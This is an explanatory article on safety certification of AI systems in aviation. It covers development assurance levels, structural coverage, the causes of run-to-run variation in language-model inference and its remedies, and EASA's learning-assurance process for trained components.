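# Certifying AI systems whose outputs vary for safety-critical use, and designing their human interfaces

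## What safety certification asks of an automated system

A function is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable damage. Flight controls, infusion pumps, car brakes and the shutdown systems of chemical plants all perform such functions, and software controls much of what they do. Before such a product goes into service, someone has to show that it meets written safety requirements. The methods for showing this were developed for machines whose behaviour engineers had specified in advance. Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems instead learn their behaviour from data, and some can answer the same question differently each time. How far the established methods apply to these systems depends on what the methods require, and civil aviation documents its requirements in unusual detail.

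The AI here is mostly machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A neural network is a machine-learning model built from layers of simple arithmetic. Its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers, determine the output for a given input and are set by training. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual training loop, in which software passes batches of data through the network, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts each one to reduce that error. Inference is the later stage, when the trained network computes an output from a new input. A large language model is a machine-learning model trained on a vast amount of text to process and generate language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, as the aviation news outlet The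 Air Current explains in its glossary.

### Certification, assurance and who does the checking

Assurance means the planned activities and evidence that justify confidence in a system. A company can do all of this without involving a regulator. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) uses an older definition of safety assurance, "justified confidence or certainty in a system's capabilities, including its safety", which doesn't specify who must be convinced.

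Certification is a formal finding, by an authority or a body it has authorised, that a product meets set requirements. In American aviation, the manufacturer shows that the product complies, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the finding.

Conformity assessment is the wider term in product regulation for any procedure that checks a product against requirements, whether the manufacturer, the buyer or an independent body carries it out. When the manufacturer does the checking and signs the declaration, this is called self-certification. American car makers certify their own vehicles against the federal safety standards, and the regulator follows up with sample tests and recalls. A product can therefore have thorough assurance behind it without a certificate from anyone outside the company, and a buyer cannot tell from the word "certified" alone who checked it.

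### From hazard to probability target

Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness rules for large aircraft requires failures with worse effects to be rarer. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes a means of compliance with that section, meaning a method the authority accepts for showing that a requirement is met. Applicants may propose another method, and the FAA will consider it.

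The work starts with a functional hazard assessment. The applicant's engineers list what the aircraft and its systems do and, for each function, work out what would happen if it stopped or went wrong. They look at functions rather than the underlying technology. One of the FAA's examples is a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind that is dangerous near the ground. Its software may be complex, but its potential failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict. Engineers assessing a neural network that did the same job would start from the same list.

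The engineers then give each failure condition a severity class, which determines both its tolerable probability and its development assurance level (DAL), aviation's grade for how rigorous development must be. The usual pairing is below.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | E |
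| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

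The average probability per flight hour is the number of times engineers predict the failure will occur over the operating life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years will fly 90 million hours, so a failure condition with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would have an expected count of 0.09. Engineers would therefore not expect it to happen on that type at all, which is how the FAA defines "extremely improbable", the term it applies to catastrophic failure conditions.

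The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde and rests on rough estimates. In the 1960s the British regulator estimated that the probability of a severe accident was about one per million flight hours, and that a tenth of such accidents came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ for all catastrophic system failures together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so the regulator assumed at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, giving 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ each. The FAA has kept the number because safety in service has remained acceptable. It does not treat the number as a goal for accident rates, or accept a calculation alone as proof if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

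Applicants reach 10⁻⁹ per hour by combining the failure rates of parts, since no manufacturer flies a billion hours before approval. Suppose a catastrophe requires two failures, and the first can go unnoticed for several flights. If the applicant keeps the chance that the first part has already failed to at most 1 in 1,000, and the second part fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the catastrophe's rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. Multiplying is valid only if the two failures are independent, so the FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

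### From severity to development assurance

These calculations deal with parts that break. Software fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code, which are present from the first flight, and not because it wears out. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) write in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a guide by engineers from NASA, the FAA and industry, that the usual statistical approaches to quality work well for physical devices but do not apply to software.

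Aviation therefore checks for development errors as well as calculating probabilities. Engineers can find mistakes in a simple system by testing it exhaustively, but a complex system has too many states to test or even list. For complex systems, the FAA accepts development assurance, which means planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The development assurance level (DAL) determines how much of this work they must do.

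A software level reflects how thoroughly people looked for mistakes. Summary tables, such as the one in Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, print a failure rate next to each level, but certification to level A does not demonstrate a failure rate below one in a billion hours. The conclusion that the software is safe enough rests on engineering judgment and a good service record.

Three industry documents guide the work. ARP4754B, published as SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), covers the aircraft and its systems. Under it, developers check that the requirements are correct and complete (validation) and that the design meets them (verification). Its companion, ARP4761A, describes methods of safety assessment, such as the fault tree, which starts from a bad outcome and traces the combinations of failures that could cause it. Developers use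 these two documents to set the requirements and level for each piece of software, then follow the third, DO-178C, to develop the software.

Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), DO-178C is an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one. It lists objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and the evidence that shows the objectives have been met. A developer who chooses it should meet every objective for the assigned level. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also allows alternatives. Its *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European counterpart of the FAA document, requires a developer who uses an alternative to show that it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and to get the agency's approval. Most developers have stayed with the standard. Holloway (2015), in *Explicate '78*, observes that compliance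 with DO-178C's predecessor, DO-178B, had been the primary route to approval for about two decades.

### Requirements, tests and structural coverage

Under DO-178C, developers refine the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements, and then into code. They record the links at every step. This traceability lets an assessor find the code and tests for a given requirement, or find out why a given piece of code exists.

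Testers derive the tests from the requirements, not the code. A tester who starts from the code tends to accept whatever it produces as correct, and will never discover a requirement that nobody implemented. But Hayhurst and colleagues explain that requirements-based tests can miss problems too. The requirements may be incomplete or too coarse. The same requirement can also lead to different code. For example, "set x to twice y" might become 2 × y, y + y or y ÷ 0.5, and the person writing the test may not know which. Most importantly, testing what the software should do cannot reveal what else it might do.

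Developers address that last problem by measuring structural coverage, which is how much of the code the requirements-based tests exercised. They can measure it in several ways, and a decision with two conditions is enough to show how these differ. Suppose a warning must sound if P (a door is unlatched) or Q (cabin pressure is low) is true.

- Statement coverage, for levels A to C, means that every statement runs at least once. A single test with P true and Q false sets off the warning and satisfies it.
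- Decision coverage, for levels A and B, means that the decision comes out both true and false. Adding a test with both conditions false achieves this. Yet a programmer who forgot Q altogether would pass both tests.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for level A only, means that each condition has been shown to change the outcome by itself. This takes a third test, with P false and Q true, and now the programmer who forgot Q gets caught.

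Trying every combination would take only four tests here, so MC/DC saves little, but the saving grows quickly as conditions are added. A decision with *n* independent conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC can be met with as few as *n* + 1 tests. For 36 conditions, that means 37 tests instead of nearly 69 billion, which would take about 22 years at a hundred tests per second. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of the logic in five level A airborne units that found two expressions with 36 or more conditions. Their tutorial dates from the time of DO-178B, but the later revision made only "relatively modest changes" to the core guidance, according to AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?*.

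Developers have to explain any code that no test has reached. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong in the software. Once they have resolved every such case, they have reasonable evidence that the software does what its requirements describe and little else. That inference depends on the code's structure mirroring its behaviour, which is not true of a neural network, since almost any input runs nearly all of its code. SAE International, the industry's own standards body, reviewed whether the existing standards are compatible with machine learning in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021).

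### The same idea in other industries

Other industries also grade rigour by risk, under different names. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* treats two of the standards below, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, as the foundation of functional safety across many domains.

| Standard | Field | Grades, from least to most strict | What sets the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in general, especially in industry | Safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to 4 | How much the safety function has to reduce the risk |
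| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) A to D | Severity of harm, exposure to the situation, and whether the driver can control it |
| IEC 62304 | Medical device software | Class A to C | The harm the software could contribute to |

People who move between fields can easily misread the letter grades, because A is the strictest grade for an aircraft but the most lenient of those listed for a car or a medical device.

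### The operator counts too

Aviation assessors examine the crew and the interface along with the equipment, much as the car standard considers the driver. Many failures are tolerable only because a pilot notices them and acts. Under the FAA's guidance, an applicant who relies on this must verify that the system indicates the failure, that the crew will recognise the indication, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly and in time. Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists judge these points together, and in complex situations they may need a simulator or flight test to confirm their view. The response must not require exceptional skill or strength. Losing a warning is itself a failure condition, classed as "major" unless the applicant can show otherwise, and unwanted alerts also need assessment. Separate rules cover the design of cockpit displays and controls.

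The safety analysis deals in probabilities as low as one in a billion, but the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew error. The analysis therefore treats the crew's response as either achievable or not. If the crew can recognise the indication and the workload is not excessive, it assumes they take the corrective action. If they cannot manage it, the applicant has to change the task or the system. An applicant may use an achievable response to argue for a milder severity class, but not as a substitute for sound system design.

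## What it means for an AI system to be non-deterministic

"Non-deterministic" can mean four different things when applied to AI systems, which have different causes and matter to an assessor for different reasons. People who doubt that AI systems can meet certification requirements often start by arguing that the systems are non-deterministic, so passing a test proves little. Their reasoning is that a passed test is good evidence only if the software will behave the same way next time.

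### Four meanings of one word

The most familiar source of non-determinism is random sampling. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw lands on a less likely token. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score. Developers use sampling to get varied text, but they can turn it off or make it repeatable. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampler that derives its random numbers from a seed, a starting number that the user can fix, so the same scores and the same seed always give the same token.

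Even with sampling off, a language model on a shared server may answer the same question differently, because rounding in the arithmetic can change the scores it gives to possible next words.

People also call a system "non-deterministic" when it always gives the same output for the same input, but nobody can predict how it will respond to a new one. For example, a neural network that finds runways in camera images may give the same answer every time it processes the same image, but its developers still can't tell from its parameters what it will do with a runway half covered in snow.

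Finally, the same question can get a different answer in June than it did in May because the system has changed, either because the supplier replaced the model behind an online service or because the model kept learning in use. A frozen model, whose parameters don't change once it is in service, rules out continued learning, and The Air Current reports that the first aviation certification efforts concentrate on frozen models. Replacement is controlled by keeping the product in its approved configuration.

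### Repeatability and predictability

We can write a system's output as S(*x*, *h*), where *x* is the declared input, such as a user's question, and *h* is everything else that might affect the output, such as the random seed, the server load, the chip and the date. The system is repeatable if S(*x*, *h*) = S(*x*, *h′*) for every input *x* and any two sets of conditions *h* and *h′* in which it is meant to work.

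Whether a system is repeatable therefore depends on what counts as input. A seeded sampler is repeatable if the seed is part of *x*, but not if it is part of *h*. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found a less obvious example when comparing one model's answers on different chips. The model's standard template inserted the current date before each question. When a set of runs continued past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different results on different chips. None would have differed without the date change, but the differences looked like a hardware effect until the researchers held the date constant.

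A system is predictable to the extent that engineers can determine in advance what it will do with an untested input. They may know the exact output or only that it will stay within some range, which is often enough for a safety requirement. They cannot instead run a copy of the system on every possible input beforehand, because there are too many. Even a 28-by-28-pixel image in which each pixel is black or white has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, or about 10²³⁶.

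The runway detector is repeatable but not predictable. A network device that waits a random time of up to 10 milliseconds before resending a message has the opposite properties. The wait differs each time, so the device is not repeatable, but it is predictable because the wait is known never to exceed 10 milliseconds. The variation does no harm if the requirement is to resend within 20 milliseconds.

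*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses these terms differently. It tests AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, and calls repeatable behaviour "consistency". It uses "predictability" to mean that an agent's stated confidence matches its record. For example, a predictable agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. This would help a user decide when to double-check the agent, but it would not let an assessor predict what the agent will do.

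### Why answers vary at temperature zero

With sampling off, an AI system's outputs can still vary, even though nothing in the calculation is random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces this variation to the way computers add numbers and, from there, to how busy the server is.

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. After each addition, the hardware rounds the result to fit. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 makes 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the small numbers first, 4 + 4 makes 8, and 1,000 + 8 makes 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition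 is not associative, meaning that the way the numbers are grouped can change the result.

A language model adds up very long lists of numbers. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run it divide this work among many small processing units, or cores. For efficiency, a server handles several users' requests together, as a batch. A large batch has enough sums to keep every core busy, so each core can do whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum into pieces, give the pieces to different cores and then add the partial results. Splitting a sum changes the grouping of its numbers, which engineers call the reduction order, and so can change the rounding.

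The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The number of requests affects how the hardware groups the sums, but the content of those requests does not enter anyone else's answer.

A single user sees outputs vary because other people's requests belong to *h*, not *x*. Given exactly the same set of requests, the whole server would produce the same outputs. Many engineers had instead blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel cores finish, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that the calculations a language model uses to generate text do not normally depend on that order. The lab also notes that a GPU can multiply the same two matrices 1,000 times and get exactly the same bits each time.

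Most rounding differences have no visible effect, because the leading token's score is well ahead of the next one's. They can change the output when the two scores are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's top choice at 32,640 points in a set of texts, running each text first alone and then in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 points (0.19%), all of them among the 4.3% of points where the two leading scores were closest. Running each text alone a second time changed nothing. Even rare changes matter, because the model generates every later token from the text so far, so one different token can change the rest of the answer.

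They also found that batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same error statistics. This suggests that the hardware follows one of a few fixed arithmetic routes and does not add noise. Some routes happen to give the same results. For texts of 512 tokens, batching made no difference at any size they tried. At 384 tokens, however, batches of 8 and 16 changed the scores at more than half of the points. A developer who tested only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the system was repeatable.

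### How much the answers vary

Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3, at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company kept the reduction order (the order in which numbers are combined, such as in a sum) constant, all 1,000 answers were identical.

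Both birthplaces are correct, so a count of distinct texts is a poor measure of how many differences matter. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on correctness in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. They ran four models with sampling off in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, which the paper summarises as accuracy varying by up to 9%. It was a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers and so has more chances to diverge.

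That set had only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the standard deviation amounts to between two and three problems. For the same model on MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. The 9% is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy varies in general. The text of the answers varied much more than accuracy did. For over 90% of the MATH500 problems, the answers differed somewhere between set-ups.

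### Remedies and their costs

The direct remedy is to use the same reduction order at every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab did this by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU. Its batch-invariant kernels do without some of the methods that keep every core busy. In the company's own trial, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual kernels, 55 with the first version of the new ones and 42 after some improvement. Gond and colleagues tested the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, and found that it produced 24% to 36% less text per second. The mode also slows other requests on the same server. When one request in a batch of 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

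Another approach is to make each rounding error smaller. Language models commonly run in a 16-bit format, BF16, which stores 7 binary digits of each number's fractional part, while the 32-bit format FP32 stores 23. Yuan and colleagues found that FP32 reduced the share of MATH500 problems with diverging answers to 2.2% but doubled the memory and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model's parameters in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for the calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share below 3.4%.

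Cooper and colleagues measured how often near-ties occur and concluded that rounding ten times more finely gives about a tenth as many flips, but that no level of precision eliminates them. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to reduce near-ties by training a model to separate its two leading scores. This cut flips by 35% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built, uses the fast kernels and checks the result afterwards:

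1. The server generates a short run of tokens in the usual way, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. It puts those tokens through the model again in a pass of fixed size. The size never changes, so neither does the reduction order, and this pass gives a repeatable reference.
3. If the two agree, the server releases the tokens to the user.
4. If they differ, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the reference token at that position, discards the rest and continues from there.

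The server also replaces the fast pass's stored intermediate results with those of the check, since small differences in them could affect later tokens. Each check yields at least one new token, so generation always advances. In trials with an 8-billion-parameter model, the server recomputed at most 11% of the tokens. When one request in 11 needed a repeatable answer, it still produced 911 tokens per second.

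With LLM-42, the server always gives the same answer, but the time it takes varies, because how often it has to roll back depends on how it batched the first pass. This variation matters more in a control loop than in a data centre. Equipment with its own processor, handling one input at a time, avoids the main problem more simply because its batch size never changes.

### What remains across different chips

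Even with these remedies for batching, different types of chip can produce different outputs. Software libraries use different kernels for each type, and the specialised matrix units in successive GPU generations round in different ways that the manufacturer doesn't document. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, with sampling off. Depending on the model and the test, the models produced different text on at least one pair of chips for 31% to 100% of problems. LayerCast reduced that share to 0.51% or less.

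ReproFuse restricts most of the calculation to operations that an international standard defines down to the last bit, and it sets the reduction order by problem size alone. Across 12 combinations of model and test, one problem still diverged, though the final answer was the same. Its developers traced the divergence to a part of the model they hadn't rewritten. ReproFuse also ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. Making chips from different manufacturers agree in this way is still an open problem.

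Integer arithmetic avoids part of the difficulty, because integer addition is exact in any order as long as the total fits in the available space. Developers often convert networks to 8-bit integers to make them smaller and faster. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (Chen, 2026) shows that outputs can still vary, because the software has to scale and round the integer total, and two kernels may do this differently. When Chen restricted the scale factors to powers of two, two kernels that had agreed on none of eight prompts produced identical text for all eight, at each of three model sizes and with little loss of quality. The test used a single graphics card, so it doesn't show whether different chips would agree.

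The chip in a certified product would normally be part of the approved design, so differences between chips matter mainly if the manufacturer tests the system on one chip and installs it on another, or has to replace a chip that is no longer made.

### The argument from determinism

The case against certifying AI systems often takes this form:

1. An authority can certify a safety-critical system only if the system is deterministic.
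2. AI systems are not deterministic.
3. So no authority can certify them for safety-critical use.

The conclusion follows only if "deterministic" means the same thing in both premises. Rabanser and colleagues state the first premise strongly, writing that the FAA "requires deterministic execution of flight-critical software". They cite a 2010 document from SAE International, not from the FAA.

The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) defines determinism as "the ability to produce a predictable outcome", generally from the preceding operations and data, in a specific period of time and with repeatability. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors (MCPs)* (2022) uses the same wording.

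Conventional hardware can also cause variation. A multi-core processor runs several programs at once on cores that share memory and other resources. The programs can delay one another, and the FAA warns that safety-critical software may then behave non-deterministically. According to Rapita Systems, which works on avionics software verification, such processors cannot meet DO-178C's definition of determinism, so the regulators took their definition from another standard, DO-297.

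The FAA allows the processors, but for the more critical software it generally asks applicants to identify the channels through which programs could interfere with one another, and to verify that their countermeasures work. It is stricter about some features, such as software that moves between cores during operation, and applicants who want to use them should explain how determinism is still guaranteed. The first premise is therefore true if "deterministic" means that any variation stays within limits that someone has worked out and checked, but false if it means that nothing may vary.

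A chatbot on a shared server with sampling switched on is non-deterministic, but not all AI systems are. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, reports that the Software Engineering Institute, an American research centre, considers the non-determinism of machine learning overstated, since engineers can control much of it by fixing random seeds and limiting parallel work. Hatta is mostly concerned with training, where two runs can produce different models. An applicant for certification can still freeze one of those models and submit it.

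*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a NASA report by Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015), offers a better first premise. It says that current certification processes assume that correct behaviour "must be completely specified and verified prior to operation". If this premise replaces determinism, the argument becomes that nobody can certify a trained model by these processes because nobody can specify and verify its behaviour in advance. This argument is much harder to answer, and it doesn't depend on outputs varying from run to run.

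A frozen vision network that processes one image at a time on a fixed chip is repeatable if its kernels add in a fixed order. The original argument then does not apply to it, but the revised one does, because a camera in flight rarely delivers exactly the same image twice and the assessor needs to know what the network will do with images it has never processed. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* describes a similar gap in a network that predicts how fast aircraft climb, for use in air traffic management. The developers had about 370 million data samples but had not yet investigated how the network would respond to an unknown airport or aircraft type, and they kept the older calculation as a fallback.

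A conventional randomised algorithm can give different results on different runs and still have a known limit on its error rate. Cryptographic software, for example, often uses the Miller–Rabin test to find out whether a large number is prime. The test makes a series of random checks. A prime passes all of them, but a non-prime passes each one with a probability of at most 1/4, so its chance of passing 20 independent checks is at most (1/4)²⁰, or about one in a trillion. Two runs on the same number could disagree, but this limit is known in advance and holds for every number. Using the same seed every time would make the test repeatable but weaker, because some non-primes would then pass on every run. An assessor therefore has good reason to prefer the version that varies. No theorem gives such a limit for a language model with sampling, so its developers have to estimate its error rate from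 tests.

Suppose that mechanics use a language model to look up how tightly to fasten a bolt. The model runs at temperature zero with batch-invariant kernels, so its answers are repeatable, but for one type of aircraft it always gives the figure for another. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of an agent's results on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. One that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because the score is designed to measure consistency separately from accuracy.

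Repeatability helps engineers once a test has found the wrong figure, because they can reproduce the error, correct it and confirm that it has gone. It also lets accident investigators replay what the model did. But it doesn't help a mechanic catch an error that testing missed, because asking again will produce the same wrong figure. A second copy installed as a cross-check will also make the same mistake on the same question, so an applicant cannot multiply the two copies' failure probabilities as if they were independent.

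## Assuring a component that was trained rather than specified

A trained component lacks the full traceability that DO-178C requires. Nobody writes down how a network should perform its function, so there are no requirements below the top level to link to code and tests.

Engineers can easily write the top-level requirement for a network that finds a runway in a camera image, including how accurately it must place the runway's edges. For conventional software, they would then describe the steps for meeting it, such as looking for two long lines that converge and ruling out roads, but a network's steps are whatever training produces. The network's intended behaviour "emerges implicitly from training", according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a comparison of European and American policy by engineers from Leonardo Helicopters,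 Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.

A mistake in the data therefore has the same effect as a mistake in the requirements. If someone labels 500 pictures of taxiways as runways, the network may learn to identify taxiways as runways, and a reviewer who reads only the written requirements won't notice the error. Inspecting the network's parameters won't reveal it either, because an individual value, such as 0.083, can't be explained in terms of runways.

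Structural coverage also loses its value. A network runs on a short program that multiplies the inputs by the parameters, adds up the products, typically replaces negative totals with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. The same few lines run for every neuron, so a single image will normally execute every line and both branches of the check for negative totals. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that one test case can achieve 100% coverage. If a developer replaced the runway network's parameters with those of a same-sized network that recognises cats, the coverage report would look the same.

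Testing that program under DO-178C is still worthwhile because it confirms that the arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show whether the parameters are good. Coverage cannot expose unwanted behaviour either, because a network has no unexecuted section to find, and its mistakes come from the same parameters as its correct answers.

SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, concluded in their 2021 review that the existing methods are not enough on their own. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers American research from 2021 to 2024, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

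### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA's response is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to the errors that can arise when a system learns from data. The resulting component should meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and handle new and slightly altered inputs. EASA published its first guidance in 2021, which Aviation Today (2021) described as a preview of what aerospace engineers could expect. Issue 02 followed in March 2024.

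Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, running down from system requirements to code and back up through testing. Learning assurance adds another V, which makes a W. Work runs down from the system requirements to the data, up through training and verification of the model, down again to the software on the aircraft's own hardware, and up to tests of the whole system. The unit that goes through all this is the machine-learning (ML) constituent, meaning one or more models together with the processing of their inputs and outputs. In order, the steps are these:

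1. Developers declare the operational domain, first for the whole system and then in finer detail for the ML constituent. For a runway detector, they might list types of runway, weather, times of day, approach angles and the camera. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a tabular language for this, because EASA defines the concepts but gives developers no further guidance on filling them in.
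2. They write requirements for the data, covering its completeness, accuracy and labelling and how well it suits the operational domain. They check the data against these requirements and divide it into training, validation and test sets. The validation set is for comparing candidate models, and the test set stays out of development.
3. They train the model offline, before it enters service, and keep records that show how they arrived at that exact model, starting from the raw data. EASA wants them to qualify the training tools if they claim credit for those tools, but it would rather they relied on the training environment as little as possible and concentrated on the frozen model.
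4. They verify the trained model on independent data, using performance measures they have defined for the purpose. They also have to show that it generalises and is robust.
5. They convert the model to run on the target hardware. Training takes place on powerful computers, with software that may be unsuitable for an aircraft. Conversion can involve rewriting the model in another programming language or storing its parameters with fewer digits, and either may alter its outputs. Developers document each transformation and demonstrate that it has not degraded the model's behaviour.
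6. They integrate the converted model into the aircraft system, develop its code under the usual software standard, and test the system against its requirements. If they later change the hardware or software platform, they have to work out which objectives to assess again.

The declared domain partly replaces traceability. Engineers can't link an output to a specific requirement, but they can check whether the input fell within the conditions they had prepared for. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on EASA's latest draft, reports that the agency calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability. The proxy is weaker than traceability because an input inside the domain can still produce a wrong output, and the domain doesn't explain why.

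EASA also asks for recorded data from operation and for explanations of the model's behaviour that engineers and investigators can use. If developers cannot fully understand the model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures for the remaining risk.

### Generalisation and robustness

A model generalises if it performs about as well on new inputs from its operational domain as on the ones its developers used. EASA asks applicants to quantify this with a generalisation bound, a limit, at a stated confidence level, on how far the error rate in operation can differ from the rate measured in development.

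There are two basic ways to calculate such a limit, and they can give very different answers. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, studied a small network that works out an aircraft's position on a runway. It has about 2,290 parameters, and its developers trained it on 179,327 images. Suppose that an output counts as an error if it is off by more than some fixed tolerance. A standard statistical result, Hoeffding's inequality, can cover every network that training might have produced. It then gives a limit, with 95% confidence, of

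√[(ln *N* + ln 40) ÷ 2*n*]

where *N* is the number of possible networks and *n* is the number of images. If each parameter takes up 32 bits, *N* is 2⁷³²⁸⁰ and the limit is 0.38. So a network that made no errors at all on its training images could still, as far as this formula goes, be wrong about 38% of new ones. With a million parameters and the same images, the limit is 7.9, or 790%, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. Researchers have tighter formulas, but this simple one shows why large networks are awkward.

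The alternative is to test the finished network on images that were not used to develop it. Only one network is then being evaluated, so *N* is 1. With the 26,396 test images in the study, the limit falls to 0.8 percentage points, and it would be the same for a network with a billion parameters.

Both calculations assume that the images are an independent random sample of what the aircraft will encounter. These images came from a flight simulator, one per second, as one type of aircraft moved along one runway. Successive images look much alike, and none shows a different runway. Showing that a sample represents the operational domain is much harder than doing the arithmetic, and Paul and colleagues list how to show this efficiently among their unanswered questions.

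Robustness concerns inputs that differ slightly from ones the developers have checked. Engineers can define it precisely: for every input within a distance ε of a given input, the output must change by no more than δ. Some software can prove such statements for a particular network. The runway network's developers kept it simple so that they could analyse it with one of these programs, Marabou. They shrank each image from 32,768 pixels to 128 (8 by 16), a resolution few people would choose for steering an aircraft.

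A proof of this kind also covers only images within a chosen distance of the original. Raindrops on the lens may change many pixels greatly, though a pilot would consider them a minor nuisance. Changing a handful of pixels might remove the far end of the centreline. EASA expects evidence about adverse and abnormal conditions as well as small disturbances, so a proof can supply only part of what an applicant needs.

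EASA set up the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) research project to find practical ways of meeting these objectives. The project covered generalisation, robustness, and the completeness and representativeness of data. EASA's *First public deliverable for Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) research project* announced a 260-page report with a general framework for most of the machine-learning steps in the W. The researchers planned to develop three test cases next, in air traffic control, maintenance and airworthiness.

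In Issue 02, EASA still expected to complete its list of acceptable methods using results from MLEAP, certification projects and work on industry standards. It had therefore set the objectives before it knew how applicants would meet them all. That order is reasonable for a regulator, but an early applicant has to propose a method and persuade the agency to accept it. MLEAP's main product so far is a framework for organising the evidence, and it doesn't provide a threshold that a developer could test against.

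### Which functions and techniques EASA will accept

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept only applications in which the machine-learning part contains nothing at DAL A or B, the two strictest levels, which apply to the most critical functions. The model must also be trained offline by supervised learning, meaning it learns from examples with known answers before it enters service. An applicant can't get a lower level for the model by arguing that it is only a small part of a larger system.

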